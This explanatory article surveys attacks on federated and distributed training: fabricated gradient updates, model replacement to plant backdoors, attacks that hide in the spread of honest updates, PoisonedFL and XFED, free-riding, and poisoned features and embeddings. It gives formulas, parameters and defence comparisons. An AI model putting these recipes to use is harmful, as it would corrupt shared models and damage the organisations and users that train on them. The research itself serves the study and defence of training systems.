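# Poisoning a model through fabricated gradients and features

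## How a participant's update enters training

Poisoning through fabricated gradients is an attack on machine-learning systems that let outside parties do part of the training computation. Each party receives the current model and is supposed to run a prescribed calculation on a set of data and return the result. A dishonest party returns numbers of its own choosing instead, and whoever runs the training usually cannot tell. In some systems the parties also exchange features, which are intermediate values that one part of a model computes and another part uses, and an attacker can fabricate those too. The attacker may want to ruin the model, or to plant a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

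Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines the updates without seeing the data. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists uses of federated learning including next-word prediction in Google's phone keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank. In 2026 two groups reported training large language models on computers that strangers contributed over the internet.

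### Gradient descent and federated averaging

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction by replacing the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Using every example for every step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small random batch, whose gradient equals the full one on average. The formula works with any vector g of the right length, regardless of its source.

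McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They worked at Google and wanted to train models on the photos and typed messages on people's phones without copying them to a data centre. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current weights.
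2. Each chosen participant splits its local data into batches and runs gradient descent over them, for a set number of passes, starting from the weights it received.
3. It returns the weights it ends up with. Its data stay where they are.
4. The server takes the weighted mean of the returned weights, in which a participant with n(k) of the n examples counts for n(k)/n. That mean is the model for the next round.

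If every participant takes a single step over all its data, the scheme is ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines. Each participant sends one gradient, and the server updates the model using their weighted mean. Longer local training reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it. The server already has the weights it sent out, so a participant can return only the change it made to them. "Update" covers both that change and a plain gradient.

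Every participant in a round begins from the server's current model, because averaging networks that started from different weights may not produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two models was bad when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

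The design requires a good deal of trust in participants. The server never sees their examples, so it cannot check how many a participant has, or whether it has any. McMahan and colleagues saw a privacy advantage in the fact that the server can discard an update after using it and does not need to know who sent it. They listed participants sending corrupted updates as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work.

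The recent open training runs keep the same loop but differ in what is hidden. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that at least 70 different participants helped to train without needing an invitation. In each round, a participant ran 30 local steps on text assigned by the organisers, subtracted its new weights from the shared ones, compressed the difference and uploaded it. Every participant then applied the plain mean of the selected differences. The text came from public collections, so there was no data to keep private, but the organisers could not watch the computation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) went further and split an 8.6-billion-weight model into seven consecutive stages, with each of 330 contributed machines holding only one stage. Each stage passed intermediate values forward to the next,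 and gradients came back.

### Fabricated updates and poisoned data

In central training, one organisation collects the data and computes every gradient. An outsider can still influence the result by publishing a web page or uploading a picture that ends up in the training set, but the organisation's own code computes the gradient from it. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, describe central and federated training with one scheme, in which a number of sources each send a message at every step. The message is a data point in central training and a gradient or a change in weights in federated learning, depending on whether the trainer trusts others to compute gradients.

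Data poisoning changes or adds training examples but still computes gradients honestly. In a gradient attack, the attacker submits a fabricated update, choosing its values directly instead of computing them through the prescribed training. For example, someone who wants a phone keyboard to suggest a certain brand could type the brand name a thousand times and let the app train as usual, which is data poisoning. Or they could replace the app with a program that writes the update itself, without typing anything, which is a gradient attack. Much of the literature calls gradient attacks model poisoning.

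Some attacks fall between the two. A participant may train on doctored data and then multiply the result by ten, or change the loss function on its own machine. Zhang and colleagues classify these as hybrid attacks. The multiplication alone makes the update fabricated, since no honest run of the procedure includes it.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that someone who poisons data can hand over the whole dataset, prove that they did every calculation correctly, and always claim that the data reflect their honest opinion. Someone who fabricates gradients has no such evidence to show, but can adapt the attack to the current model in every round. A data supplier in central training often delivers only once, before training starts.

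Every poisoned dataset leads to some update, so a participant can achieve anything it could with bad data by sending the corresponding update directly. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, draws this conclusion and also asks which fabricated updates an attacker could reproduce, or at least approximate, with data alone. It conjectures that fabricated updates are provably stronger, but reports no known formal result. Much of the later disagreement about how seriously to take gradient attacks stems from the lack of such a result.

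### Goals, knowledge and attacker share

The least targeted attack is an availability attack, which makes the model useless on ordinary inputs. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on certain inputs. The survey's example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but handles everything else normally, so a check of overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A backdoor can amount to an availability attack if it is tied to a feature that all inputs happen to share, because it then ruins the model as a whole.

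Bouaziz and colleagues add the goal of slowing training, which costs the victim money when the model is large. The attacker picks an update that makes the average perpendicular to the honest gradient. A small step in that direction barely changes the loss, so the round is wasted.

Other participants want a reward for work they did not do and have no wish to harm the model. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the case of a participant without any data who constructs updates to collect a reward or the right to use the finished model. In the simplest attack in Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, the free-rider returns the weights exactly as it received them. A server can easily spot a participant that never changes anything, so they also studied a version disguised with random noise. They proved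 that under such attacks the shared model can still converge to the one the honest participants would have reached. In a single round, if nine participants send +1 and a tenth sends 0, the mean is 0.9 instead of 1, and training moves a little more slowly. Some free-riders do have the data and the hardware, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), another survey, lists them separately as selfish free-riders.

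Money makes this goal more pressing in the open language-model runs. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the training method behind Covenant-72B, states that the scheme rewards participants purely on an analysis of the updates they submit. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-weight model, in which only updates from the 15 top-scoring participants in each round entered the average. The score depends mainly on how much an update lowers the loss on a small sample of text. The scoring also compares how much the update helps on the participant's assigned text and on other text. If it helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score, because that pattern suggests a copied update. A free-rider in that run has to fabricate an update that looks like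 useful work, which is much harder than sending zeros.

Attackers' knowledge varies as much as their goals. Every attacker has at least its own data and the current model, which the server must send to all participants. With these, it can send random noise or an honest gradient with its sign reversed. An attacker that can also see the honest participants' updates, by eavesdropping or colluding with others, can make its own resemble them. If it knows the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine updates, it can search for the most harmful vector the rule will accept. Bouaziz and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the model and the rule but not the honest updates, which it must estimate from a separate sample of similar data. Researchers who want a guarantee for a defence tend to assume an attacker that knows everything, because a defence that holds against it also holds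 against any weaker attacker.

The attacker share is the fraction of a round's updates that the attacker controls. It depends heavily on the setting. A phone network may draw a few thousand devices per round from hundreds of millions, so one hijacked phone supplies less than a thousandth of a round's updates and may never be chosen again. When a handful of banks train a model together, all of them usually take part in every round. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributors per round, so a single contributor's share was about 6%. Where joining is free, one person can also register many times. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) studied backdoors, usually with just one malicious participant, while Zhang and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 24 out of 50 on a small digit-recognition model. Over that range, the model's accuracy fell by 15% under random noise and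 by 35% under reversed gradients. The share matters a great deal for methods this simple, but an attacker that sees the other updates doesn't need a large share when the updates are combined with a plain mean.

### Why the plain mean has no defence

Suppose n participants each send an update, the server takes the mean, and one participant wants that mean to equal some value u. It adds up the honest updates and sends

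n × u − (sum of the honest updates).

When the server adds everything together the honest updates cancel, n × u remains, and division by n gives u.

Suppose ten participants train a model with a single weight. Nine are honest and each send +1, but the attacker wants the average to be −1, so it sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The sum is then 9 − 19 = −10 and the mean is −1, which moves the model as far as the honest average of +1 would have, but in the opposite direction. With a million weights, the attacker repeats this calculation for each one. In federated averaging, participants return whole models, and the attacker can return any set of weights, so it can replace the model for the next round with one message.

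In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if a server multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results, a single attacker can force the sum to be any vector it likes. The attacker subtracts the honest participants' weighted contributions from the vector it wants and divides by its own multiplier. A smaller multiplier only means that the attacker has to send a larger update. For example, if 999 of 1,000 participants send +1, the attacker can drag the mean to −1 by sending −1,999. The server could set the attacker's multiplier to zero, but it would have to know which participant is the attacker.

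The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computer networks, which described the generals of a Byzantine army trying to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In distributed computing, the word has since described a component that may behave in any way. Malice is one possible cause, and Blanchard and colleagues also mention stalled processes and skewed data.

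Their proof assumes an attacker that sees all the honest updates before it sends its own. In practice a rough guess works nearly as well, because averaging divides the error in the estimated total by the number of participants. If the attacker in the small example believes that each honest update is 1.1, it sends −19.9, and the mean is −1.09 instead of −1. Several attackers can also split the required total between them. Two colluding attackers among ten participants, facing eight honest updates of +1, need a total of −18, so each sends −9.

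The attack is easy to spot, since a −19 stands out among nine ones. Covenant-72B rescales updates by their median size so that none can dominate. If that reduces the −19 to −1, the mean is 0.8 and training continues. The result of Blanchard and colleagues does not apply to rescaling, because the multipliers depend on the updates that arrive instead of being fixed in advance. Rescaling leaves open what an attacker can achieve with an update of ordinary size.

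## The case that a freely chosen update is more dangerous than poisoned data

The stronger argument that gradient attacks are more dangerous than poisoned data concerns updates that look normal, since a server can shrink or discard an obvious outlier, such as a fabricated −19 among honest values of +1. An attacker who poisons data has to accept whatever gradient the data produce at the current model, but one who writes the update directly can set each entry separately, and a modern network has millions of them. This attacker can also write a new update each round after receiving the latest model, and some attacks require no data.

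*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies only fabricated updates because data poisoning did little to reduce the accuracy of federated models in the earlier experiments it cites. Like most work on the subject, it concerns availability attacks, whereas the best-known early attack aimed to plant a backdoor.

### Scaling up a finished model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model X on its own machine with a mixture of ordinary examples and backdoor examples, so that X behaves normally except on the chosen inputs. It then tries to make the server adopt X in place of the current model w. If n participants count equally and the server adds η times their mean update to w, the attacker sends

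(n/η) × (X − w).

The multiplier cancels the division the server performs when it averages the updates. With 100 participants and η = 1, the multiplier is 100. If the server applies only half of the mean in each round, the multiplier rises to 200.

To control the mean exactly, the attacker would also have to subtract the honest updates, which it usually cannot see. In model replacement, the attacker ignores them, which works best late in training, when the model has almost settled and honest updates are small and partly cancel. Suppose one weight stands at 0.500 and the attacker wants 0.530. With 100 updates in the mean, it sends 100 × 0.030 = 3. If the other 99 updates add up to 0.1, the mean is 0.031 and the weight becomes 0.531. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that an attacker chosen for a single round could immediately take the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

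The attack depends on sending a very long update, so limiting the length of updates makes it much less effective. If honest updates have length 1 and the server shortens anything longer to 1, an attacker who needs to move the model by 0.5 can move it at most 0.01 per round. The attacker must then take part in at least 50 rounds, while the honest participants pull the model back.

### Hiding in the spread of honest updates

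Honest participants have different data and therefore send different updates. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, used this disagreement as cover. For each entry of the update, the attacker estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, and every corrupt worker sends

μ − zσ.

The attacker wants to shift its values as many standard deviations (z) from the mean as the defence will tolerate. If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, the attacker needs two of the 26 honest workers to reach a majority of 26, so two honest values must lie further below the mean than its own. In a normal distribution, 2/26 (7.7%) of values lie more than 1.43 standard deviations below the mean, so z = 1.43.

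A common defence is for the server to take the median of each entry. When the server sorts the 50 values, the two outlying honest ones come first and the 24 fabricated ones fill places 3 to 26. The median lies between places 25 and 26, so it equals the attacker's value exactly. A plain mean would move by 24/50 × 1.43, or about 0.69 standard deviations. Such a shift can matter a great deal, because participants' values often vary by more than their average. If the honest values have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, the fabricated value is about −0.62, and the median moves the weight in the wrong direction.

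All of this relies on the attacker controlling nearly half of the workers. With 10 corrupt workers among 50, 16 of the 40 honest values (40%) would have to lie further out than the fabricated one, and z drops to 0.25. An attacker can still choose a larger z and risk rejection. Baruch and colleagues reported a 50% loss of accuracy with 20% of workers corrupt on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

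Later tests were less favourable to the attack. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) gave the attacker access to every honest update and control of about 17% of the participants. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 2.1% to 2.3% under a plain mean and fell slightly under the median. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, measured more damage on pictures of clothing. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each entry before averaging, left the model with 59.9% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack or defence. They also found that the attack weakened considerably as the participants' data became more alike, as one would expect, since it hides in their differences.

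### Fitting the update to the defence

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the choice of update into an optimisation problem. Let g be the combined update that the server would compute without an attack, and g′ the one it computes with the attack. Let s contain the sign of each entry of g, so that +1 marks a weight that honest training would increase and −1 one that it would decrease. The attacker looks for the fabricated updates that maximise

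sᵀ(g − g′).

This sum grows as the server's step falls short of the honest step, and grows further once the step reverses direction. The attacker needs the honest updates or a good substitute for them to compute g, and also needs the aggregation rule to compute g′.

Huang and colleagues show how much the attack can weaken when the attacker guesses the wrong aggregation rule. They ran the version that its inventors wrote for the trimmed mean and the median, without adapting it to other defences. On pictures of house numbers, the model reached 86% accuracy without attack or defence. Under attack, accuracy dropped to 19.6% with the trimmed mean but stayed at 81.9% with Multi-Krum, which averages the updates that lie closest to their neighbours.

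Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, offered two attacks for the case in which the attacker does not know the rule, called Min-Max and Min-Sum. Both start from the mean μ of the honest updates and add a fixed direction p, for instance the exact opposite of the mean:

μ + γp.

Min-Max and Min-Sum limit γ in different ways. In Min-Max, the fabricated update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from the fabricated update to all honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. A filter that screens updates by distance is then unlikely to remove the fabricated one.

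These limits leave considerable room in a large model. Suppose every honest update lies at a distance r from the mean, and the deviations are roughly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors with many entries tend to be. Two honest updates are then √2 × r apart. A fabricated update at distance γ from the mean, in another perpendicular direction, lies √(r² + γ²) from each honest one, so Min-Max allows γ to be as large as r. If the honest mean is shorter than r, the attacker can point its update opposite the honest mean and still satisfy the condition. In a federation of 50 participants, 20% of them corrupt, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, found that Min-Max raised the error rate on clothing images from 10.5% to 43.1% under Multi-Krum. Under the median, the rate rose only from 12.3% to 18.3%.

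Guo and colleagues also proposed a way to strengthen all of these attacks. Networks have many more weights than they need, and research on pruning suggests that a fairly small number of large weights accounts for most of their performance. Earlier attacks changed every weight, which wastes effort and makes the update easier to notice. The new method confines the poison to a narrow chain of neurons, which they call a pill. The chain has one neuron in each layer until the last two, where it has one per class. To find it, the attacker starts at a random neuron in the first layer and repeatedly moves to the neuron in the next layer with the largest connecting weights, until the chain reaches the end of the network.

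The attacker then runs an existing attack but keeps only the part that falls on the chain. The attacker fills the rest of the update with the average of the honest updates that the corrupt participants would have sent. The weights between the chain and the rest of the network shrink towards zero over the rounds, which protects the poison from honest training. Finally, the attacker rescales both parts so that the update matches honest ones in direction and distance.

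The simplest attack tested reverses the sign of an honest update. Multi-Krum normally stops it, keeping the error rate at 10.8%, almost the same as without an attack, but concentrating the reversal on the chain raised the error rate to 76.4%. Concentration strengthened the attack in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and aggregation rule, and the average gain was 27 percentage points. With 10% of participants corrupt instead of 20%, the average gain fell to 14 points, and the reversed sign under Multi-Krum reached only 16.2%. Concentration can weaken an attack when there is no defence to evade. Under a plain mean, ordinary sign reversal produced an error rate of 94.3%, compared with 66.7% for the concentrated version.

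These results support the view that it matters whether the attacker can choose the vector freely, because training on bad examples normally changes weights throughout the network, and the attacker has no direct way to keep most of them unchanged.

### Attacks without data or inside information

The attacks that rely on the spread of honest updates need those updates, or data similar enough to produce imitations. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, described an attack that uses neither. The attacker registers fake participants, which for a phone network could be emulated phones running on a laptop. It picks a random model w′, and in each round every fake participant sends

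λ × (w′ − w),

where w is the current model and λ is a large number. The shared model gradually drifts towards w′, which is useless. In the tests by Xie and colleagues on handwritten digits, the attack pushed the error rate to 90% under a plain mean, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes. When the server limited the length of updates, the error rate was 31%. Multi-Krum held it at 2.8%, against 2.1% without an attack.

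Huang and colleagues set out to evade such filters without any real data. An attacker might be in this position in, for example, a study of a rare disease, where outsiders can join but cannot easily obtain medical records. They first tried sending random weights, but Multi-Krum admitted only 2.6% of these updates on clothing images and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. They then invented images and trained on them, in two variants.

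In the first variant, the attacker passes a random picture through an adjustable filter and tunes the filter until the current shared model considers every class equally likely. In the second, a small generator network learns to produce images that the shared model does not assign to a certain class, which the attacker has picked at random. In both cases the attacker labels the invented images with one randomly chosen class and trains its copy of the model on them. It adds a penalty to the loss,

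‖w − w(t)‖ − ‖w(t) − w(t−1)‖,

where w stands for the weights in training and w(t) and w(t−1) are the last two shared models. The second part is constant during local training, so in effect the penalty discourages large changes. In the first variant, it raised the share of fabricated updates that got past Multi-Krum on clothing images from 42% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and house numbers against four defences: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and Bulyan, which applies a trimmed mean after Multi-Krum. The attacker controlled 20% of the 100 participants, and ten participants were chosen per round. On clothing images, the first variant reduced accuracy from 82% to 52.6% under Multi-Krum and to 21.9% under the trimmed mean, but only to 70.8% under Bulyan. On house numbers, the second variant reduced accuracy from 86% to 26.4% under Multi-Krum.

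The CIFAR-10 results overstate the effect of the attack. The drop in accuracy looks just as large, from 50% to between 12% and 25%, but Huang and colleagues measure every drop from a model trained without any defence, so the figure includes accuracy lost to the defence itself. They acknowledge that the median performs poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack when participants' data are heterogeneous. The model was also weak before any attack, because they trained it on a tenth of the images.

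Invented images did more damage than real ones in the same procedure on the clothing dataset and CIFAR-10, so an attacker who has real data may still do better with invented images. But the attack is weaker evidence that arbitrary vectors are dangerous. Its updates come from training on images, so it is close to data poisoning, even though the images are artificial and the loss has an extra term. Only the random weights in the study were made without any training, and the defences rejected nearly all of them.

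### Pushing in one direction throughout training

Xie and colleagues argue that earlier attacks lose much of their effect because the attacker plans each round separately, so the fabricated updates may increase a weight in one round and decrease it in the next. They measured how often this happens while attacking a digit-recognition model protected by the trimmed mean. Under MPAF, more than 35% of the entries in the fabricated updates changed sign from one round to the next. Under the attack of Fang and colleagues, the figure was around 10% for nearly 1,000 rounds, during which the model was badly damaged. It then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

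An attacker that pushes a weight by one unit in the same direction for 100 rounds moves it 100 units. If the direction has a 40% chance of flipping after each round, the weight typically ends up only about 12 units from where it started.

Their own attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random sign for every weight before it starts and never changes it. Call this list of signs s. In round t, each fake participant sends

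kᵗ ⊙ s, with kᵗ = λᵗ × vᵗ.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The unit vector vᵗ sets the relative size of the entries, and λᵗ sets the overall length. The attacker can choose s at random, because moving a network far enough in almost any random direction reduces its accuracy to that of random guessing. It is harder to get the updates past a defence the attacker does not know, using only the shared models that the server sends out.

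To compute vᵗ, the attacker takes the shared model's change in the previous round and subtracts its own last update, rescaled to the length of that change. It treats the remainder as an estimate of what honest participants sent. The attacker then takes the remainder's absolute values and scales the result to length 1, so that the fabricated update is large in the entries where honest ones are large. To compute λᵗ, it multiplies the length of the shared model's last change by a factor c, which starts at 8. An update eight times as long as the shared change is less conspicuous than it sounds, because averaging updates usually produces a change much shorter than the individual updates.

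The attacker then checks whether its updates are getting through. It compares the shared model's total change over the last 50 rounds with s and counts the weights that moved in the intended direction. If the server had filtered out all of the attacker's updates, about half the weights would match by chance. In a model with a million weights, chance alone would produce more than about 501,200 matches only one time in a hundred, so the attacker takes a higher count as a sign that the defence is letting its updates in. If the count is lower, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but never reduces it below 0.5.

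Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, and the server chose 10% of them in each round. They ran the attack on five datasets (digits, clothing images, shopping records, CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters) against a plain mean and eight defences. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the model did no better than guessing, or close to it. The CIFAR-10 error rates can be compared with those for older attacks. FLTrust, in the last column, compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset.

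| Attack | Plain mean | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Length limit | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| A Little Is Enough | 35% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| Fang and colleagues | 72% | 44% | 52% | 50% | 58% | 33% |
| Min-Max | 95% | 45% | 55% | 49% | 63% | 34% |
| Min-Sum | 51% | 41% | 46% | 49% | 43% | 47% |
| MPAF | 90% | 35% | 61% | 68% | 90% | 34% |
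| PoisonedFL | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The comparison favors the older attacks, since Xie and colleagues gave those in the second to fifth rows every honest update, while MPAF and PoisonedFL had none. PoisonedFL did not always cause the most error. On shopping records under the trimmed mean, the attack of Fang and colleagues reached an error rate of 70% and PoisonedFL 54%. FLAME, a filter designed against backdoors, limited the error on those records to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack.

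A fixed list of signs could reveal the attacker, because updates from honest clients do not keep the same signs for thousands of rounds. Xie and colleagues built a detector for this pattern, then evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

### Infected devices that work alone

Fake participants have to pass any checks a system makes on new devices. Hijacking real devices avoids those checks, but Mouri and colleagues point out that coordinating the devices can expose the attack. In a network of a million phones, a 20% share means 200,000 infected phones, and most attacks require them to exchange information and agree on an update in every round. A firewall may notice the traffic, and the whole attack fails if investigators find the central server that coordinates it. Mouri and colleagues therefore designed XFED for malware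 that acts on each phone without communicating with other infected phones.

The malware trains honestly on the phone's own data to obtain a local model φ. It then sends

φ − μ × φ/‖φ‖,

where μ is a length that it estimates from the shared models it has received. The authors also tried a version that subtracts the signs of φ instead, which was usually weaker. In their notation φ is the complete set of weights, so the subtraction shrinks every weight towards zero. Honest local models all start from the same shared model and stay fairly close to it, which means that the infected phones push in nearly the same direction without having to agree on one.

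To find μ, the malware records how much each weight of the shared model changed in every past round. For each weight, it takes the median of these changes and adds four times their median distance from that median. If a weight changed by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 thousandths, the median is 2 and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5. Their median is 1, so the result is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 thousandths. μ is the length of the vector of these results. Using medians keeps a few unusual rounds from distorting the estimate.

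Mouri and colleagues tested the XFED attack against a plain mean and nine defences on six datasets: digits, handwritten letters, clothing images, CIFAR-10, shopping records and measurements of human activity. In these tests 20% of participants were malicious, and most of the federations were small, with everyone taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, XFED reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points under Multi-Krum, 26 under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean and 68 under FLAME. Only FLTrust held up throughout, losing at most 9 points. On digits, making 5% of participants malicious was enough to defeat five of the defences, including FLAME.

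The same experiments suggest that the PoisonedFL results may not generalise well. Mouri and colleagues also ran PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 and measured a loss of 3 points under Multi-Krum and 9 under FLAME, while Xie and colleagues had reported increases in error of 55 and 43 points for the same two defences. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, because the effect of PoisonedFL builds slowly. The CIFAR-10 run of Mouri and colleagues lasted 255 rounds, while the digit experiments of Xie and colleagues lasted more than 2,000. The number of participants is a less likely explanation, because PoisonedFL also did little against FLAME in a simulation with 50,000 devices. Mouri and colleagues may also have tuned PoisonedFL less carefully than Xie and colleagues, who had designed the attack.

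### Updates that imitate work

Free-riders use the same freedom to pass off a fabricated update as a real contribution. In the noise-disguised attack that Fraboni and colleagues studied, the noise shrinks during training to mimic honest updates, which also get smaller.

Lin and colleagues described a better disguise that requires no training. The free-rider subtracts one recent shared model from the next and sends the difference as its update. This update has a realistic size and points in a direction honest participants recently took. PoisonedFL and XFED use the same public information to make their harmful updates look ordinary.

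A copied update can be almost harmless to training. Suppose nine honest participants send +1 in every round and a tenth, the free-rider, sends the previous round's mean. If the first mean is 0.9, the second is (9 + 0.9)/10 = 0.99 and the third is 0.999, so the free-rider barely slows training. The server still loses, because it pays for work that wasn't done and believes the model has learned from data that was never used. A free-rider couldn't use poisoned data instead, because they would still have to train on it, and their aim is to avoid training.

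### What the attacker must see and control

Many of the reported results depend on information that an outsider would struggle to get. *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum need the honest updates, or enough similar data to imitate them. Fang and colleagues' attack is fully effective only if the attacker also knows the aggregation rule. Huang and colleagues doubt that an attacker could read honest updates in practice, since participants send them only to the server and can encrypt them. Guo and colleagues' method needs less information, because the attacker estimates honest behaviour from the participants it has already corrupted. XFED needs the data on each infected device. MPAF, PoisonedFL and the attacks with invented images need only the shared models, so keeping honest updates secret does not stop them.

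Attacks that work without this knowledge still need a sizeable share of the participants. PoisonedFL controlled about 17% of them in its main tests, and XFED and the attack using invented images controlled 20%. Huang and colleagues did not go below 10%, saying that earlier research had found smaller shares ineffective. XFED's success with 5% on digits is an exception, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could control even that much of a large phone network. Model replacement needs only one participant, but the server must accept an update 100 times the normal size.

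The evidence is thinnest on the comparison with poisoned data. Mouri and colleagues cite four works for their statement that data poisoning does little harm, and two of these are their own studies of support vector machines, which are much simpler classifiers than neural networks. Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they replaced invented images with mislabelled real ones, but simple mislabelling is a weak form of data poisoning. An attacker could construct examples whose gradient matches a chosen fabricated update, a technique known as gradient inversion, and none of these experiments included such an attacker.

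## Attacks through submitted features and activations

An attacker can send the server a fabricated list of weight changes, or interfere earlier in the computation by supplying artificial features for the network to process. The term "feature poisoning" covers attacks on three kinds of system. In ordinary federated learning, a participant can alter or invent the inputs in its own dataset. When several companies hold different information about the same people, one company can send a false embedding, which is the vector its part of the network produces from a person's record. When many machines each run a few layers of one large network, a machine can pass on false activations, which are the outputs of its layers, or false gradients.

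### Invented inputs in a participant's own data

*Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines feature poisoning as adding enough noise to the features of training examples to affect the shared model. In an image classifier, the features are pixel values. The altered image passes through the participant's copy of the network, and the backward pass turns the resulting loss into an ordinary update. This is data poisoning as long as the attacker follows the training procedure.

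Recent attacks use generative models to make the inputs. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adapts a pair of networks that train against each other. A generator produces pictures from random noise and a class label, while a discriminator learns to distinguish real pairs of picture and label from generated ones. The attacker takes real pictures from one class, gives them the label of another and presents them to the discriminator as real pairs. If the classes are rust and bird's nests on power lines, the generator learns to produce pictures of rust when given the label "bird's nest", so its pictures already carry the wrong label.

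Liu and colleagues tested the attack on power-line faults, steel defects and surface textures. Eight of the 20 participants were malicious, and from round 50 of 200 these eight trained only on generated pictures. On average, the shared model put 83.97% of test pictures from the source class into the attacker's chosen class. That was 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points more than under three older attacks. (The abstract mistakenly gives 83.97% as the improvement.) Overall accuracy fell by about 9 points. With defences in place, the attack's success rate averaged 67%, compared with 16% to 30% for the older attacks. Its success rate against the FLAME defence was 56.5%.

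The attacker share of 40% is high, and the largest dataset had only 3,920 training pictures. The attack also relied on the generated pictures being imperfect. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator for longer, its output became almost identical to real pictures of the source class. The attack then amounted to swapping labels, and its success rate fell.

In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that pictures from such generators are too alike, so a server that monitors participants' models over time may notice an unnatural consistency. They use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures step by step and then makes more varied pictures from pure noise. An adjustable vector sets the strength of the poison. Their attacker wants to lower overall accuracy and can change its dataset but not its training. Sun and colleagues compared seven attacks on five datasets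 against eleven defences, and report that theirs did more damage while looking less anomalous. If other groups confirm this, it will weaken the claim by Mouri and colleagues that data poisoning does little to reduce accuracy.

The server can't inspect the inputs, but it can run the submitted model on its own data. Raza and colleagues have the server train a reference model on a public dataset and record the activations of its last hidden layer. A second model, the auditor, learns what normal activations look like. The server then loads each participant's weights into the reference model, runs public test data through it and measures the share of activations that the auditor flags as abnormal. If the auditor flags 4% of the reference model's activations on its training data and 6% on its test data, the server adds the 2-point difference to the 6% and rejects any participant above 8%. This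 requires public data that cover every class and that the attacker can't tamper with. Such data exist for heart recordings, one of the two applications Raza and colleagues tested, but may not exist for a rare disease.

### Embeddings from a party that holds some of the columns

If the training data form a table with one row per person, participants in ordinary federated learning hold different rows, while those in vertical federated learning hold different columns. For example, a bank and an insurance company may have the same customers but record different transactions (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *VILLAIN*). *BadVFL*, another study of backdoors in this setting, mentions financial fraud detection as a growing use. In the version that *VILLAIN* attacks, each training step runs as follows.

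1. Each party feeds its columns for a customer into its own network, the bottom model, and sends the resulting embedding to the server.
2. The server adds the embeddings together or joins them end to end, and a top model makes a prediction from the result.
3. The server, which alone knows the correct answer, computes the loss and updates the top model. It sends each party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's embedding.
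4. Each party uses this gradient to update its bottom model.

The server can't recompute a party's embedding because it has neither that party's columns nor its bottom model. It can check that the embedding has the right number of entries and compare it with those the same party sent for other customers with the same label.

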